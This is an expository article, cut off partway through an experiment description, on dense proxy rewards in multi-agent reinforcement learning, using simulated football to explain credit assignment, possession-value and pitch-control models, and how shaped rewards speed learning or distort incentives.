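# Dense proxy rewards in multi-agent reinforcement learning: how they speed up learning and how they distort it

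## Why learning teams are given extra rewards

Multi-agent reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which several programs, called agents, learn by trial and error in a shared environment. After each round of actions the agents receive a number, the reward, and over many attempts they learn to favour the actions that bring more of it. In many team tasks the reward that matters is rare. A football team gets one when somebody scores, and most of a match passes without a goal. Designers therefore often add a second, much more frequent reward, computed from a quantity that experts associate with winning, such as possession of the ball or control of space. Researchers call this *reward shaping*.

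In *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games*, Lu, Schwartz and Givigi (2011) cite two early uses of added rewards: a robot that learned to press keys in 1992 and a group of mobile robots that learned to forage in 1994. In *Distilling Reinforcement Learning Tricks for Video Games*, Kanervisto, Scheller and colleagues (2021) list denser hand-made rewards among the tricks behind successful agents for games such as StarCraft II, Dota 2 and Doom. They note that academic papers rarely cover such tricks because each one fits a particular game. Added rewards can make a nearly hopeless learning problem manageable, but a team can also learn to collect them and still lose the match.

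### One attack as a learning problem

In a simulated match, one learning player starts an attack with the ball in the opponents' half. At each step, the program reads the *state*, which is the positions and speeds of the ball and all the players. It then picks an *action*, such as running in some direction, passing or shooting. The rule that turns states into actions is the *policy*, usually a neural network that gives each action a probability. The simulator then advances the match by one step and returns a reward, which is 0 at almost every step and +1 if the ball goes in. One attack, ending in a goal or the loss of the ball, is an *episode*.

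Learning means changing the policy so that it brings in more reward over the whole episode, and for that the program needs a single total. Baghi, Sjölund and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Sample Efficiency in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Simulated Football Games*, write this total, the *return* from step $t$, in the standard way:

$$G_t=\sum_{k=0}^{\infty}\gamma^k r_{t+k+1}$$

Here $r$ is the reward at each step and $\gamma$, the *discount factor*, is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The choice of $\gamma$ matters a lot in a long game. At 0.99, a goal 100 steps away counts for about 0.37 of its full value, and one 500 steps away for less than 0.01. At 0.995, the goal 500 steps away counts for about 0.08, and at 1 it keeps its full value.

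### Several learners in one game

With more than one learner, the same ingredients make up a *Markov game*, or stochastic game. It consists of $n$ agents, a set of states, a set of actions for each agent, a discount factor, a reward function $R_i$ for each agent $i$, and a transition function that gives the probability of each next state. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and all the agents' current actions. In football experiments, each player usually acts on its own observation, which may leave out part of the state.

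The reward functions determine the type of game. If all agents share one reward, the game is fully cooperative. If two sides have exactly opposite rewards, $R_1=-R_2$, it is *zero-sum*. Games in between are *general-sum*, with a mixture of common and conflicting interests. A football match in which goals are the only reward is cooperative within each team and zero-sum between the teams. If the designer also gives the scorer a personal bonus, the team is no longer fully cooperative, because two forwards on the same side now compete for the shot.

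A single learner has a best policy. In a game, what is best for one agent depends on the others, so theorists look for a *Nash equilibrium*: a set of policies, one per agent, from which no agent gains by changing its own policy alone. Lu and colleagues state the condition as an inequality. Write $V_i$ for the return agent $i$ can expect from state $s$, $\pi_i^*$ for its own policy and $\pi_{-i}^*$ for the policies of all the others. Together these policies form an equilibrium if

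$$V_i(s,\pi_i^*,\pi_{-i}^*)\;\ge\;V_i(s,\pi_i,\pi_{-i}^*)$$

for every state, every agent and every alternative policy $\pi_i$ open to that agent. An equilibrium need not be a good one. Suppose a midfielder never passes into space and a winger never runs there. The midfielder gains nothing by starting to pass, and the winger gains nothing by starting to run. Both would do better if they changed together.

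### How rarely a goal arrives

Much of the evidence on football comes from Google Research Football, an open-source 3D simulator with the ordinary rules of the game, including offside, free kicks and cards. A program can control one player or a whole team against a rule-based opponent whose difficulty the user sets. A full 90-minute match takes 3,000 steps. At each step a player chooses from 19 actions, including eight directions of movement, several kinds of pass, a shot, a sprint and a sliding tackle. The simulator's scoring reward is +1 for a goal scored and −1 for a goal conceded. Scoring also depends partly on chance. In *TiZero*, which presents a system for the 11-a-side game, Lin, Huang and colleagues (2023) point out that the same shot from the same position sometimes goes in and sometimes misses.

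Researchers usually leave the goalkeeper to the simulator's own rules and train the other ten players. Those ten make 30,000 choices over a match, and at each step they have up to $19^{10}$ joint actions, about six trillion. In a goalless match every choice earns a return of zero, so the learner has no basis for preferring one to another. A team early in training that loses 3–0 receives only three rewards in the whole match, each −1, which give it some information about how to avoid conceding but none about how to score.

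In *Boosting Studies of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning on Google Research Football Environment*, Song, Jiang and colleagues (2023) found that five-a-side teams trained with only the scoring reward consistently learned to keep the ball without moving forward or attacking. They think this was probably because the teams scored too few goals early on and conceded too many, so the reward reinforced only caution, but they did not test this explanation separately. They had less of this problem in the 11-a-side game, and suggest that when the program controls more players, one of them is more likely to score by chance.

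The problem can be more severe in strategy games. In *Self-Supervised Goal-Reaching Results in Multi-Agent Cooperation and Exploration*, Nimonkar, Shah and colleagues (2025) tested several learning methods on StarCraft II team battles, with a reward only for success. In four of the battles, the existing methods never succeeded. Calculating returns more carefully would not help in these cases, because the reward is zero in every episode the learner has seen.

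Researchers still use the scoring reward. Two papers from 2026, *Episodic Memory Temporal Consistency for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* and *Retaining Suboptimal Actions to Follow Shifting Optima in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, train on it alone and describe its difficulty as a feature of the test. However, they use short practice scenarios, such as three attackers against one defender and a goalkeeper, where a team acting at random has some chance of scoring.

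### Credit over time and credit among players

Even when a goal does come, the learner has to work out which actions led to it. This problem is called *credit assignment*, and a team has to solve it both over time and across agents.

Part of the problem is assigning credit over time. Lu and colleagues give the example of football, where the reward follows a long sequence of actions and the learner must divide the credit among them. A goal at step 900 may owe a great deal to a tackle at step 700 and nothing to the 150 steps of sideways passing in between, but all of those steps precede the same +1. Discounting divides the credit crudely, by giving more of it to later actions. *An Empirical Study on Google Research Football Multi-agent Scenarios* (Song, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) compared three discount factors in the full 11-a-side game and found that teams learned fastest and most steadily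 with $\gamma=1$, which means no discounting. At 0.995 and 0.99, the learner's estimates of future return swung widely and became increasingly pessimistic during training.

The other part concerns the players, because all ten receive the same +1, including the full-back who was standing still. *Embedding Contextual Information through Reward Shaping in Multi-Agent Learning* (Gu, De Silva and colleagues, 2023) describes two familiar results of a shared reward: one agent does most of the work while the others stand idle, and an agent that made a poor decision gets positive feedback because its teammates made up for it. Players without the ball are affected most. Lin and colleagues single them out as hard to train because nearly everything they do, such as a decoy run, affects the score through other players' actions.

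Both problems get worse when the teammates are all learning at once. A winger's run into space is worthless while the midfielder cannot yet hit a long pass, but becomes valuable a few thousand episodes later, once the midfielder has learned to. Data about which actions lead to goals therefore goes out of date as teammates improve. It is also harder to tell who deserves the credit for an improvement, because every player's behaviour is changing at the same time. A reward that arrives soon after the action and depends mostly on the player who took it would ease both problems.

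Four learning algorithms recur in the experiments, and they differ mainly in how they handle the shared reward:

- Value Decomposition Networks (VDN) estimate a value for each player's actions from that player's own observation, add these up into a team value, and fit the sum to the shared reward.
- Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) trains a policy together with a critic, a second network that estimates returns, and limits how far the policy can move in one update.
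- Independent PPO (IPPO) applies PPO to each player using only that player's information.
- Multi-Agent PPO (MAPPO) lets the critic see the full state during training, while each player still acts on its own observation.

The choice of learning algorithm can matter as much as the choice of reward. In the 11-a-side benchmark by Song and colleagues, which used a denser reward throughout, IPPO won about 53% of matches and MAPPO about 45%. QMIX, which is similar to VDN but combines the players' values more flexibly, won none. But if a team is rewarded only for goals, a goalless match provides no reward to divide among the players, however good the algorithm is at dividing it.

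### What designers add

Some terms need fixing here. The *true outcome* is what the designer wants from the episode, here winning the match, as the task's own reward measures it. A *proxy* is a measurable quantity that stands in for the true outcome because it is available more often. The shaped reward, on which the team actually trains, has the general form

$$R' = R + wF$$

where $R$ is the task's own reward, $F$ is the reward the designer computes from the proxy, and $w$ is the weight of the added term.

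Google Research Football has a simple built-in $F$, the checkpoint reward. *Generalized Intention Modeling in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses it in the standard way, where the attacker receives 0.1 the first time it has the ball in each of ten zones on the opponents' side of the field. The zones add up to 1.0, the same as a goal, so the total reward in an episode is at most 2.0.

Other designers reward several behaviours at once. Baghi and colleagues follow the design of TiZero and add four small terms to the reward for scoring. The team earns 0.0001 for every step in which it controls the ball and 0.05 for every successful pass. It loses 0.00002 for each pair of teammates who stand too close together and 0.001 when a player leaves the field. Before discounting, holding the ball for all 3,000 steps earns only 0.3, but twenty successful passes earn as much as a goal.

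Gu and colleagues use a reward closer to what a football analyst would compute. At every step, their agents receive an estimate of how dangerous the current position is, in addition to the goal difference. The estimate combines pitch control (who would win the ball at each spot) with possession value (how likely a possession is to end in a goal). Their study is the running example below.

Besides shaped rewards, other methods can help teams learn when success is rare. Lin and colleagues start their football teams close to the opponents' goal against weak opposition and raise the difficulty in ten levels, so that the teams score early in training. Baghi and colleagues, who also train football teams, add a bonus for reaching unfamiliar states. Nimonkar and colleagues use no hand-made rewards. Their agents learn how to reach whatever states they happen to reach, and apply that knowledge to the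 one state that counts as success. They argue that dense rewards confine agents to solutions the designer already knows. The objection is fair, but both football systems keep their shaped rewards alongside the other methods.

### Speed and incentives

An added reward can affect both how fast a team learns and which behaviour is worth learning, and the two effects need to be assessed separately. An experimenter can measure the effect on speed by plotting true outcomes, such as goals or wins, against the number of training steps. The second effect concerns the result of successful training, and depends on whether the policies that earn the most under $R+wF$ also earn the most under $R$. A change in which behaviour earns the most reward is an *incentive distortion*, and it can occur however quickly the team learns.

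The five-a-side teams that would not attack show why leaving the reward alone is not a safe choice for a designer. Their scoring reward was undistorted, yet they learned to keep the ball for a goalless draw. A better policy existed under that reward, but they did not find it. A slightly distorted reward that led them to the opponents' goal might well have produced more wins.

In the 11-a-side experiments by Song and colleagues, one training run, with $\gamma=0.995$, failed under the ordinary scoring reward. When they reduced the penalty for conceding, the same run learned to beat the simulator's strongest built-in opponent, and it learned fastest with the penalty at 0.2. In the form $R+wF$, setting the penalty to 0.2 means adding 0.8 to the ordinary reward for every goal conceded. This distorts the aim of winning, since a team that loses 4–1 still gets a positive total reward, $1-4\times0.2=+0.2$.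 The distortion did no visible harm against this opponent, because its players kept getting caught offside when the learning team charged forward. Song and colleagues warn that an opponent without that weakness could easily exploit the charge.

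## How possession value and pitch control are calculated

The danger estimate in Gu and colleagues' reward has two parts, possession value and pitch control, which football analysts developed to study professional matches. The reward an agent receives depends on how the analysts calculate them.

### A possession as a Markov chain

Most possessions end without a shot, so shots and goals are of little help in valuing a midfield pass. *Measuring the effectiveness of playing strategies at soccer* (Pollard and Reep, 1997) divided matches into possessions and valued each one as the probability of scoring minus the probability of conceding. In 2011 the analyst Sarah Rudd modelled a possession as a *Markov chain*, a set of states with fixed probabilities of moving from one to another. Each state describes where the attacking team has the ball and how the defence is arranged (*Evaluating actions*,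 from the online course Soccermatics). Two further states, a goal and the loss of the ball, end the possession. The value of a state is the probability that a possession in that state ends in a goal.

A second page of the course, Soccermatics' *Markov chains*, works through a small case with three zones. From midfield, the next action keeps the ball in midfield with probability 0.25, takes it into the penalty box with probability 0.20, takes it to the wing with probability 0.10 and scores directly with probability 0.05. In the remaining 40% of cases the team loses the ball. The value of midfield therefore satisfies

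$$v_M = 0.05 + 0.25\,v_M + 0.20\,v_B + 0.10\,v_W$$

and the box and the wing have similar equations. Solving the three together gives 0.150 for midfield, 0.252 for the box and 0.120 for the wing. A winger who cuts the ball back to midfield raises the team's chance of scoring by 0.030, and a midfielder who then plays it into the box adds another 0.102.

*Attacking Contributions*, by the data company StatsBomb, applied Rudd's method to seven leagues over most of two seasons. Its model has 84 states: 38 zones, each with and without pressure from a defender, and eight set-piece situations such as corners. In the most dangerous zone, a possession ended in a goal 19.2% of the time when the player was under pressure and 8.3% of the time when the player was free. Pressure itself is unlikely to help the attacker, but defenders probably close down the best positions within a zone, so pressure is a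 sign that the chance was already good. This is acceptable for comparing players, but a reward computed from the same table would give attackers credit for attracting a defender.

### Expected threat

The best-known descendant of Rudd's model is *expected threat*, or xT, which Karun Singh presented in *Introducing Expected Threat (xT)*. Singh divides the pitch into a grid of 16 by 12 zones and takes four quantities for each zone $z$ from a season of Premier League matches:

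- $s(z)$, how often a player with the ball there shoots
- $m(z)$, how often the player moves the ball instead, by passing or dribbling
- $g(z)$, how often a shot from there goes in
- $T(z\to z')$, how often a move from there ends in zone $z'$

The value of the zone is then

$$xT(z)=s(z)\,g(z)+m(z)\sum_{z'}T(z\to z')\,xT(z')$$

The first term covers shooting immediately, and the second covers moving the ball and gaining the value of the zone it reaches. Because each zone's value depends on the others, Singh starts with every value at zero and applies the equation repeatedly. The first round counts only immediate shots, the second adds moving the ball once and then shooting, and after $n$ rounds $xT(z)$ is the probability of scoring within the next $n$ actions. The values settled after four or five rounds.

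An action's value is the xT of the zone where it ends minus the xT of the zone where it starts. In one Arsenal attack, Mesut Özil's pass moved the ball from a zone worth 0.077 to one worth 0.158, and Sead Kolašinac's next pass moved it to one worth 0.171. Özil therefore gets 86% of the credit for the two passes, although only Kolašinac's would usually be recorded as an assist.

Several simplifications matter when xT is used as a reward. Singh counts only completed moves, which ignores the risk of losing the ball and overrates zones where teams often lose it. The socceraction library's guide, *Expected Threat (xT)*, therefore recommends using xT only for actions that keep possession. The model's only input is the ball's location, so, as Everett (2023) points out in *Contextual xT using Spatial Event Data*, the threat is the same whether or not the defence is in position.

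Maps of this kind can also give the ball a higher value near a team's own goal than in midfield. Soccermatics reproduces one, for the 2019–20 Premier League, that gives the probability that the team in possession scores before the ball goes out of play. The probability is 37.7% right in front of the opponents' goal, 0.6% at the centre circle and 2.5% in the team's own six-yard box. A team rewarded according to this map would receive about four times as much for holding the ball in front of its own goal as for holding it at the centre circle.

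### Pitch control

*Pitch control* takes the players into account. It is the probability that a given team would control the ball if it were at a given spot on the field. The analyst William Spearman and his colleagues derived it in 2017 from a model of passing. According to *Expected passes*, a later study of pass difficulty, they simulated the paths of the ball and the players for 10,875 passes and treated each pass as a trial that either succeeds or fails.

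The model starts from the positions and velocities of the players and the ball. From a player's top speed and acceleration, it calculates how soon the player can reach a given spot. The player then needs a moment to bring the ball under control, which takes no more than a second in 90% of cases, according to Training Ground Guru's *William Spearman*, an account of his methods. The usual equation for player $j$ is

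$$\frac{dC_j}{dt}=\Big(1-\sum_k C_k(t)\Big)\,f_j(t)\,\lambda$$

Here $C_j(t)$ is the probability that player $j$ has gained control by time $t$, $f_j(t)$ is the probability that the player has arrived by then, and $\lambda$ is the rate at which a player who has arrived gains control. The bracket is the probability that nobody has the ball yet, so its sum runs over both teams. Analysts fit $\lambda$ and $\sigma$, which sets how uncertain the arrival times are, by choosing the values that make the recorded successes and failures most probable. A team's pitch control is the sum of $C_j$ over its players after enough time for somebody to win the ball.

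Suppose an attacker reaches the ball exactly half a second before the only defender nearby. If a player who reaches the ball controls it within a second 90% of the time, the control rate $\lambda$ is about 2.3 per second, and the attacker has a 68% chance of controlling the ball before the defender arrives. In the remaining 32% of cases, each player is equally likely to control it first, so the attacking side's pitch control at that spot is 68% + 16% = 84%. Repeating the calculation for every cell of a grid produces a map of pitch control across the field.

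### Multiplying control by value

Gu and colleagues lay the two maps on top of each other. For each cell $c$ they multiply the attackers' pitch control $C_c$ by the possession value $V_c$, which they take from a model of Rudd's type, and add up the products:

$$E=\sum_c C_c\,V_c$$

The values $V_c$ stay fixed, while the controls $C_c$ change at every step as the players move. The agents in this study are defenders, so a lower sum is better for them. They conceded fewer goals with this reward than without it.

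The table shows the calculation on a pitch of four cells, with invented numbers. In the example, a defender who was pressing the ball in central midfield drops back in front of the goal.

| Cell | Possession value | Attackers' control before | Product before | Attackers' control after | Product after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near goal, centre | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.180 | 0.30 | 0.090 |
| Near goal, wing | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.050 | 0.45 | 0.045 |
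| Midfield, centre | 0.04 | 0.40 | 0.016 | 0.80 | 0.032 |
| Midfield, wing | 0.02 | 0.70 | 0.014 | 0.75 | 0.015 |
| **Sum** | | | **0.260** | | **0.182** |

The defender's move raises the attackers' average control of the pitch from 55% to 57.5%, but the sum falls by 30% because they lose control where it is worth most. A reward based only on territory would have penalized the defender for this move.

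Gu and colleagues describe the sum as a measure of how likely the situation is to develop into a scoring chance. The sum increases with danger, but it is not a probability. Splitting each of the four cells into four smaller ones with the same control and value quadruples the first sum to 1.04, and a probability cannot exceed 1. Because the size of the reward depends on how fine the grid is, the designer has to account for the grid's resolution when choosing the weight $w$.

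The formula doesn't estimate where the ball will go next, but Spearman's 2018 scoring-opportunity model does. According to *Evaluation of Team Defense Positioning by Computing Counterfactuals Using StatsBomb 360 Data* (2023), the model multiplies three probabilities for each point on the pitch: that the next action on the ball happens there, that an attacker controls the ball there, and that a shot from there scores. The first probability sums to 1 over the whole pitch, so adding up the products for all points gives a true probability.

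The extra factor can change how a move is scored. In the four-cell example, suppose the next action has probabilities of 0.1, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.2 of happening in each cell, from top to bottom. The weighted sum then falls only from 0.039 to 0.037 when the defender drops back. The unweighted sum counts open space in front of goal as equally dangerous whether or not anyone can pass the ball there soon.

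### Values from the positions of all players

Later models estimate the value of a possession from the whole arrangement of players in one step. Javier Fernández, Luke Bornn and Daniel Cervone brought this approach, called *expected possession value* or EPV, to football in 2019. (Gu and colleagues use the same name for their simpler values, which depend only on location.) *Revisiting Expected Possession Value in Football* (Overmeer, Janssen and Nuijten, 2025) describes a model for passes. It takes the positions and velocities of all players and the position of the ball, including its height. It outputs the probability that the team in possession scores within 15 seconds minus the probability that it concedes, a value between −1 and 1.

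For every possible destination $x$ of a pass, neural networks estimate the probability $S(x)$ that the pass succeeds, the value $V_s(x)$ if it does and the value $V_u(x)$ if it fails. The value of the pass is

$$V(x)=S(x)\,V_s(x)+\big(1-S(x)\big)\,V_u(x)$$

Another network estimates $L(x)$, the probability that the player attempts a pass to $x$. Summing $L(x)V(x)$ over the pitch gives a single value for the situation, with each location weighted by how likely the player is to pass there.

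Possession value can be negative if it counts the chance of conceding as well as the chance of scoring. In one example from Overmeer and colleagues, completing a certain pass would give the passing team a 1.52% chance of scoring and its opponents a 1.99% chance, so the completed pass has a value of −0.0047. Singh's xT has no term for conceding, so it cannot give a position a negative value.

### How accurate the models are

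Overmeer and colleagues trained the EPV model on matches from the top Dutch league and the 2022 World Cup. For completed passes in the Dutch league, its predictions differed from the observed frequencies by an average of 0.0016. A model can have a small average error like this and still be wrong in the few situations that matter most, because few passes lead to a goal within 15 seconds.

Their benchmark checks for this with 50 pairs of situations, each made by altering a real one, for example by moving a player. Three experts, including members of the Dutch football association, all had to agree on which of the two offered the more valuable pass. The first version of the model matched their choice on 68% of pairs, or 70% after further training on World Cup matches. Adding each location's distance and angle to the goal as inputs hardly changed the average error but raised agreement to 78%,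 because the earlier versions had undervalued positions near the penalty area.

The model's 78% score comes from only 50 pairs, so its 95% confidence interval runs from about 65% to 87%. Guessing would score 50%. The score also doesn't show how the model compares with its rivals. Overmeer and colleagues tried to rebuild the 2021 model by Fernández and colleagues for comparison, but could not get it to train properly. In three of the eleven errors, the model gave a higher value to the situation in which a player was offside and the pass was bound to fail. A reward from this model could therefore encourage passes that the referee in Google Research Football would stop.

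Two projects from 2026 value the movements of players without the ball, which most older models ignore. *Strategic Multi-Agent Learning for Interpretable Action Valuation of All Players in Football* (Ide, Someya and colleagues, 2026) estimates values for all 22 players from 95 matches in Japan's top league. An existing method, which values each player as an independent decision-maker, rated running forward as the best option in 99.21% of off-ball situations. Under the paper's own method, which draws on game theory, no direction was rated best in more than 17.63% of them. Good players do not always run forward, so the existing method's result is clearly wrong. The new method's wider spread is more plausible, but it does not prove the new values right, and the researchers report weaknesses in how the method handles defensive positioning.

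Such values are hard to check because nobody can observe the true value of an action. Umemoto, Ide and colleagues (2026), in *Does 3D Pose Improve Action Valuation in Football?*, compared their model's values with how Champions League attacks ended. Adding data on players' body posture clearly improved the predictions in three of 50 comparisons and worsened them in twelve. Removing the prediction of players' actions from the training objective had a larger effect, raising the correlation between the model's values for shots and a standard estimate of scoring chances from 0.23 to 0.60.

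This comparison relies partly on other proxies. When an attack led to no goal at either end, its "result" was the value of the ball's final location on a published grid. The comparison also covers only actions that players took. Umemoto and colleagues stress that it does not validate the values of the alternatives, and a learning agent will try many of those.

### Whose play the values describe

All these models estimate what happens when professionals continue the attack. In reinforcement learning this is the value of a state under a fixed policy. Van Roy, Robberechts and colleagues (2023), in *A Markov Framework for Learning and Reasoning About Strategies in Professional Soccer*, write it as

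$$V_\pi(s)=\sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\sum_{s'}P(s,a,s')\big[R(s,a,s')+\gamma V_\pi(s')\big]$$

where $P$ is the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. The policy $\pi$ is the mixture of passes, dribbles and shots that a real team chose over a season. If the policy changes, the values change too, even though the pitch and the rules stay the same.

Possession values differ even between professional teams. When Singh drew separate maps for Manchester City and Tottenham, the two had similar shapes, but City's values were much higher because City turned more of its possessions into goals. Professional teams also don't follow the best possible policy. Van Roy and colleagues changed the policy in their model and estimated that teams would score roughly one more goal per season if they shot more often from outside the penalty box.

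For a team of agents the gap is much wider. At the start of training, the agents can barely shoot, so having the ball in front of the opponents' goal is worth almost nothing to them. A reward based on the Premier League map still gives them 0.377 for having it there. This may help by leading them to where they can learn to score. Later they may find moves that work in the simulator but no professional team plays, and the map will undervalue the positions these moves depend on. They may also reach arrangements of players that never occur in the match data, so no evidence supports the model's estimate there.

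### Possession and winning

Possession share, the percentage of time a team has the ball, is a much cruder proxy than any of these values, and its link to winning is harder to establish. *Understanding Midfielder Importance in Soccer via Markov Chain Analysis* (2025) examined 38 league matches each for Tottenham and Barcelona in the 2021–22 season. In the matches these teams won, their midfielders had a larger share of possession. The analysis does not account for the opponents' tactics or strength. Both teams probably keep the ball more easily against weak opponents, whom they would beat anyway.

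The score can also bias the comparison in the opposite direction, because a losing team has to attack and tends to have the ball more, while the leading team can sit back. A fair test would compare matches between teams of similar strength and count possession only while the score is level. The two-team study does neither, so it cannot show whether holding the ball causes wins. The estimate about long shots is a reason to doubt that it does, because it suggests that more long shots would have brought more goals, even though a missed shot usually gives the ball away.

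### Proxies in other tasks

Outside football analytics, reward designers mostly use quantities read directly from the simulator, which require no human data or fitted model. *Vision-Based Generic Potential Function for Policy Alignment in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier reward for StarCraft II that depends on a unit's remaining health, and one for Google Research Football that uses only the distance between the ball and the goal. These measurements are exact, but unlike a possession value they are not in units of the true outcome, so the designer has to guess how much a point of health or a metre of distance is worth.

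How closely proxy rewards follow success depends on the task. In a StarCraft battle, damage dealt is the health the enemy has lost, but an amount that would destroy one unit may leave five still shooting if it is spread evenly among them. In foraging, an agent's distance to the nearest food is a good guide if it can collect the food alone, but a poor one if two agents have to arrive together. Queue length and average speed at a junction are close to what a traffic engineer wants, which is short journeys, but a set of traffic lights can shorten its own queue by sending cars on to a junction that is already full.

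## How dense rewards speed up learning

A dense reward can give a learner feedback long before it first succeeds. It can also reduce how far ahead the learner has to look, make good actions easier to tell from bad ones, and, in ball games, give players feedback on what they do away from the ball. A reward can have one of these effects without the others.

### Reaching the first reward

A walker starts at the left end of a line, next to a wall, with a goal $n$ cells to its right. At each step it moves one cell left or right, except that a step into the wall leaves it where it is. If the only reward is at the goal, the walker has no basis for preferring either direction, so it moves at random and takes $n(n+1)$ steps on average to arrive, or 420 steps when $n = 20$.

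A dense proxy reward adds +1 for each step towards the goal and −1 for each step away from it. The walker leaves the wall with probability one half at each step, so it receives its first non-zero reward after two steps on average, however far away the goal is.

The gap widens once the walker starts to learn. Suppose it uses one-step Q-learning, a standard method that keeps an estimated value for each action in each cell. The walker takes the action with the higher estimate, breaking ties at random. After each step it updates the estimate for that action, using the reward and the discounted value of the cell it reached. With a reward only at the goal, the first success raises only the estimate for the final step. The second success raises the estimate for the step before that, so the walker needs $n$ successes to learn the whole path. With progress rewards, a single step left from any cell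 beyond the wall is enough to teach it to move right from that cell. It has learned the whole path by the time it first reaches the goal, which takes $2n$ steps on average.

| Distance to goal | First reward, goal only | First reward, with progress | Path learned, goal only | Path learned, with progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 110 | 2 | 485 | 20 |
| 20 | 420 | 2 | 3,270 | 40 |
| 100 | 10,100 | 2 | 348,350 | 200 |

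This is the best case for a dense reward, because progress along the line always leads to the goal. If the only route first led away from the goal, the same reward would push the walker into a dead end. Many team tasks also require a fixed sequence of different actions. *CooT* (2025) describes the cooking game Overcooked, in which the cooks get no reward until they have filled a pot, fetched a plate and delivered the soup.

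### Parts of the task the learner can skip

A learner with no guidance may have to search a whole maze to find the goal. Gupta, Zhai and colleagues (2022), in *Unpacking Reward Shaping*, proved that a reasonable guess at the value of each state can remove much of this search. They modified UCBVI, an algorithm that explores by optimism: it adds a bonus to the estimated value of rarely tried actions and then takes the action with the highest total. The designer supplies a guess $\tilde V(s)$ and a factor $\beta\ge 1$ such that

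$$V^*(s)\le\beta\,\tilde V(s)$$

in every state, where $V^*(s)$ is the return of the best policy from there. The modified algorithm uses smaller bonuses where the guess is low and caps its own estimates at $\beta\tilde V$. Some actions lead to states whose cap is too low to compete with the best action available. The algorithm soon stops choosing them, and it also stops visiting any state that lies only behind them.

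Gupta and colleagues measure the benefit by *regret*, the total return the learner loses over $T$ episodes compared with the best policy. Leaving out logarithmic factors, the main term in their bound is

$$H\,\beta\,\tilde V^{\max}\sqrt{|S_{\text{rem}}|\,|A|\,T}$$

where $H$ is the length of an episode, $|A|$ is the number of actions and $S_{\text{rem}}$ is the set of states that the guess could not rule out. Without a guess, every state would count. The average loss per episode shrinks in proportion to $\sqrt{|S_{\text{rem}}|/T}$, so ruling out half the states roughly halves the number of episodes needed to reach a given average loss.

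Their maze experiments fit this account. The guess helped a lot when the learner started in the middle of a corridor with the goal at one end, because the learner could ignore the other half. The guess helped less in a corridor that led in only one direction.

The theorem covers a single learner in a task with a limited set of states, and it assumes a good guess of the optimal values. In the mazes, the researchers made this guess by multiplying the true optimal values by random factors. A designer who does not know those values cannot do this. Their algorithm uses the guess only for bonuses and caps and never adds it to the reward, so the bound does not directly apply to the rewards that football researchers use. And if the guess is too low along the best route, as possession values from professional matches might be, the algorithm can rule that route out.

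### A shorter horizon

With discount factor $\gamma$, a learner in effect looks about $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps ahead, which is 100 steps at 0.99. Learning gets harder as this horizon grows. Simply lowering $\gamma$ makes the learner short-sighted, but a guess about the future can replace some of what it no longer sees. Cheng, Kolobov and Swaminathan (2021), in *Heuristic-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, do this by changing the reward and the discount factor together:

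$$\tilde r(s,a)=r(s,a)+(1-\lambda)\,\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[h(s')\big],\qquad \tilde\gamma=\lambda\gamma$$

Here $h(s')$ is the guessed value of the next state and $\lambda$ lies between 0 and 1. The learner faces the original task when $\lambda=1$, and considers only the immediate reward and $h(s')$ when $\lambda=0$. With $\gamma=0.99$ and $\lambda=0.95$, the horizon falls from 100 steps to about 17. During training, $\lambda$ rises towards 1, so the guess gradually loses its influence.

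Cheng and colleagues prove that the learner's shortfall from the best policy is the sum of two parts. One is its failure to solve the shortened task, which tends to shrink as the horizon does. The other is the bias that arises because the shortened task may have a different best policy. If $h$ is within $\epsilon$ of the true optimal values everywhere, this bias is at most

$$\left(\frac{1-\lambda\gamma}{1-\gamma}\right)^2\epsilon$$

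In the example above, that is about $35\epsilon$, so in the worst case a small error in the guess can lead to a large loss. Adding the same constant to every value of $h$ has no effect, because only the differences in $h$ between states matter.

The values of a mediocre policy can therefore be a good guess. In an experiment on a line of ten cells, the best policy was always to go right, although one step on the way carried a penalty. One guess used the values of a random policy, and the other used those of a short-sighted policy that earned more from the starting cell. With $\lambda=0.5$, only the random policy's values led to the best policy. Those values rose toward the right end of the line.

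The theory assumes one learner in an environment whose rules stay fixed, so it does not cover teammates who are still learning.

Potential-based shaping, which adds the change in $h$ to the reward at each step, does not shorten the horizon unless the discount factor also changes. Cheng and colleagues tested it on simulated robots and found that it did worse than the original reward. They suggest that the changed scale of the rewards disrupted the learning algorithm. However, Kliem and Dasgupta (2023) found in *Reward Shaping for Improved Learning in Real-time Strategy Game Play* that the same kind of reward led to faster learning and higher scores in a one-on-one game of capture the flag. Shaping can therefore help without shortening the horizon.

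### Telling good actions from bad ones

Suppose a midfielder can either keep the ball or try a forward pass, and the attack ends in a goal 2% of the time after the first choice and 4% of the time after the second. If goals are the only reward, the learner needs about 580 attacks of each kind before the expected difference is twice its standard error. Everything that happens after the midfielder's choice adds noise to the comparison.

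Now suppose the midfielder immediately receives the value of the resulting position as a reward. Keeping the ball earns 0.02 every time. A pass succeeds 80% of the time and earns 0.05 when it does and nothing when it fails, so passing still earns 0.04 on average. The only remaining noise is whether the pass succeeds, and four passes are enough to meet the same standard.

The critic in methods such as PPO can eventually give the learner the same help, but it first has to learn the values from goals. A ready-made map of values skips that stage, but it helps only if it is right for this team. If the map overrates the place where the pass arrives, the learner will settle on the wrong action just as quickly.

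### Players away from the ball

A defender who covers a dangerous space may prevent a goal without touching the ball. A reward for goals does not immediately reflect this, but a reward based on control of space changes at once, as it did when the defender dropped back in the four-cell example.

Such a reward can also discourage defenders from crowding together. Suppose teammates have already cut the attackers' control in front of the goal to 5%. Another defender there can reduce the danger by at most $0.30\times0.05=0.015$, but one in central midfield, where the attackers' control is 80%, can reduce it by up to $0.04\times0.80=0.032$. Gu and colleagues give this effect as one possible reason why a centre-back moved up to challenge the attackers while teammates covered the goal. But the danger estimate is based on the whole team's position, so the learning algorithm still has to work out whose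 movement changed it.

### Four defenders against six attackers

Gu and colleagues tested their reward on four defenders in Google Research Football. The defenders faced six attackers controlled by the simulator's built-in program. The researchers kept the goalkeeper still on the line because a good save would have spared the defenders the reward penalty for poor defending. Each episode ended when the attackers scored, a foul occurred or the ball went out of play.

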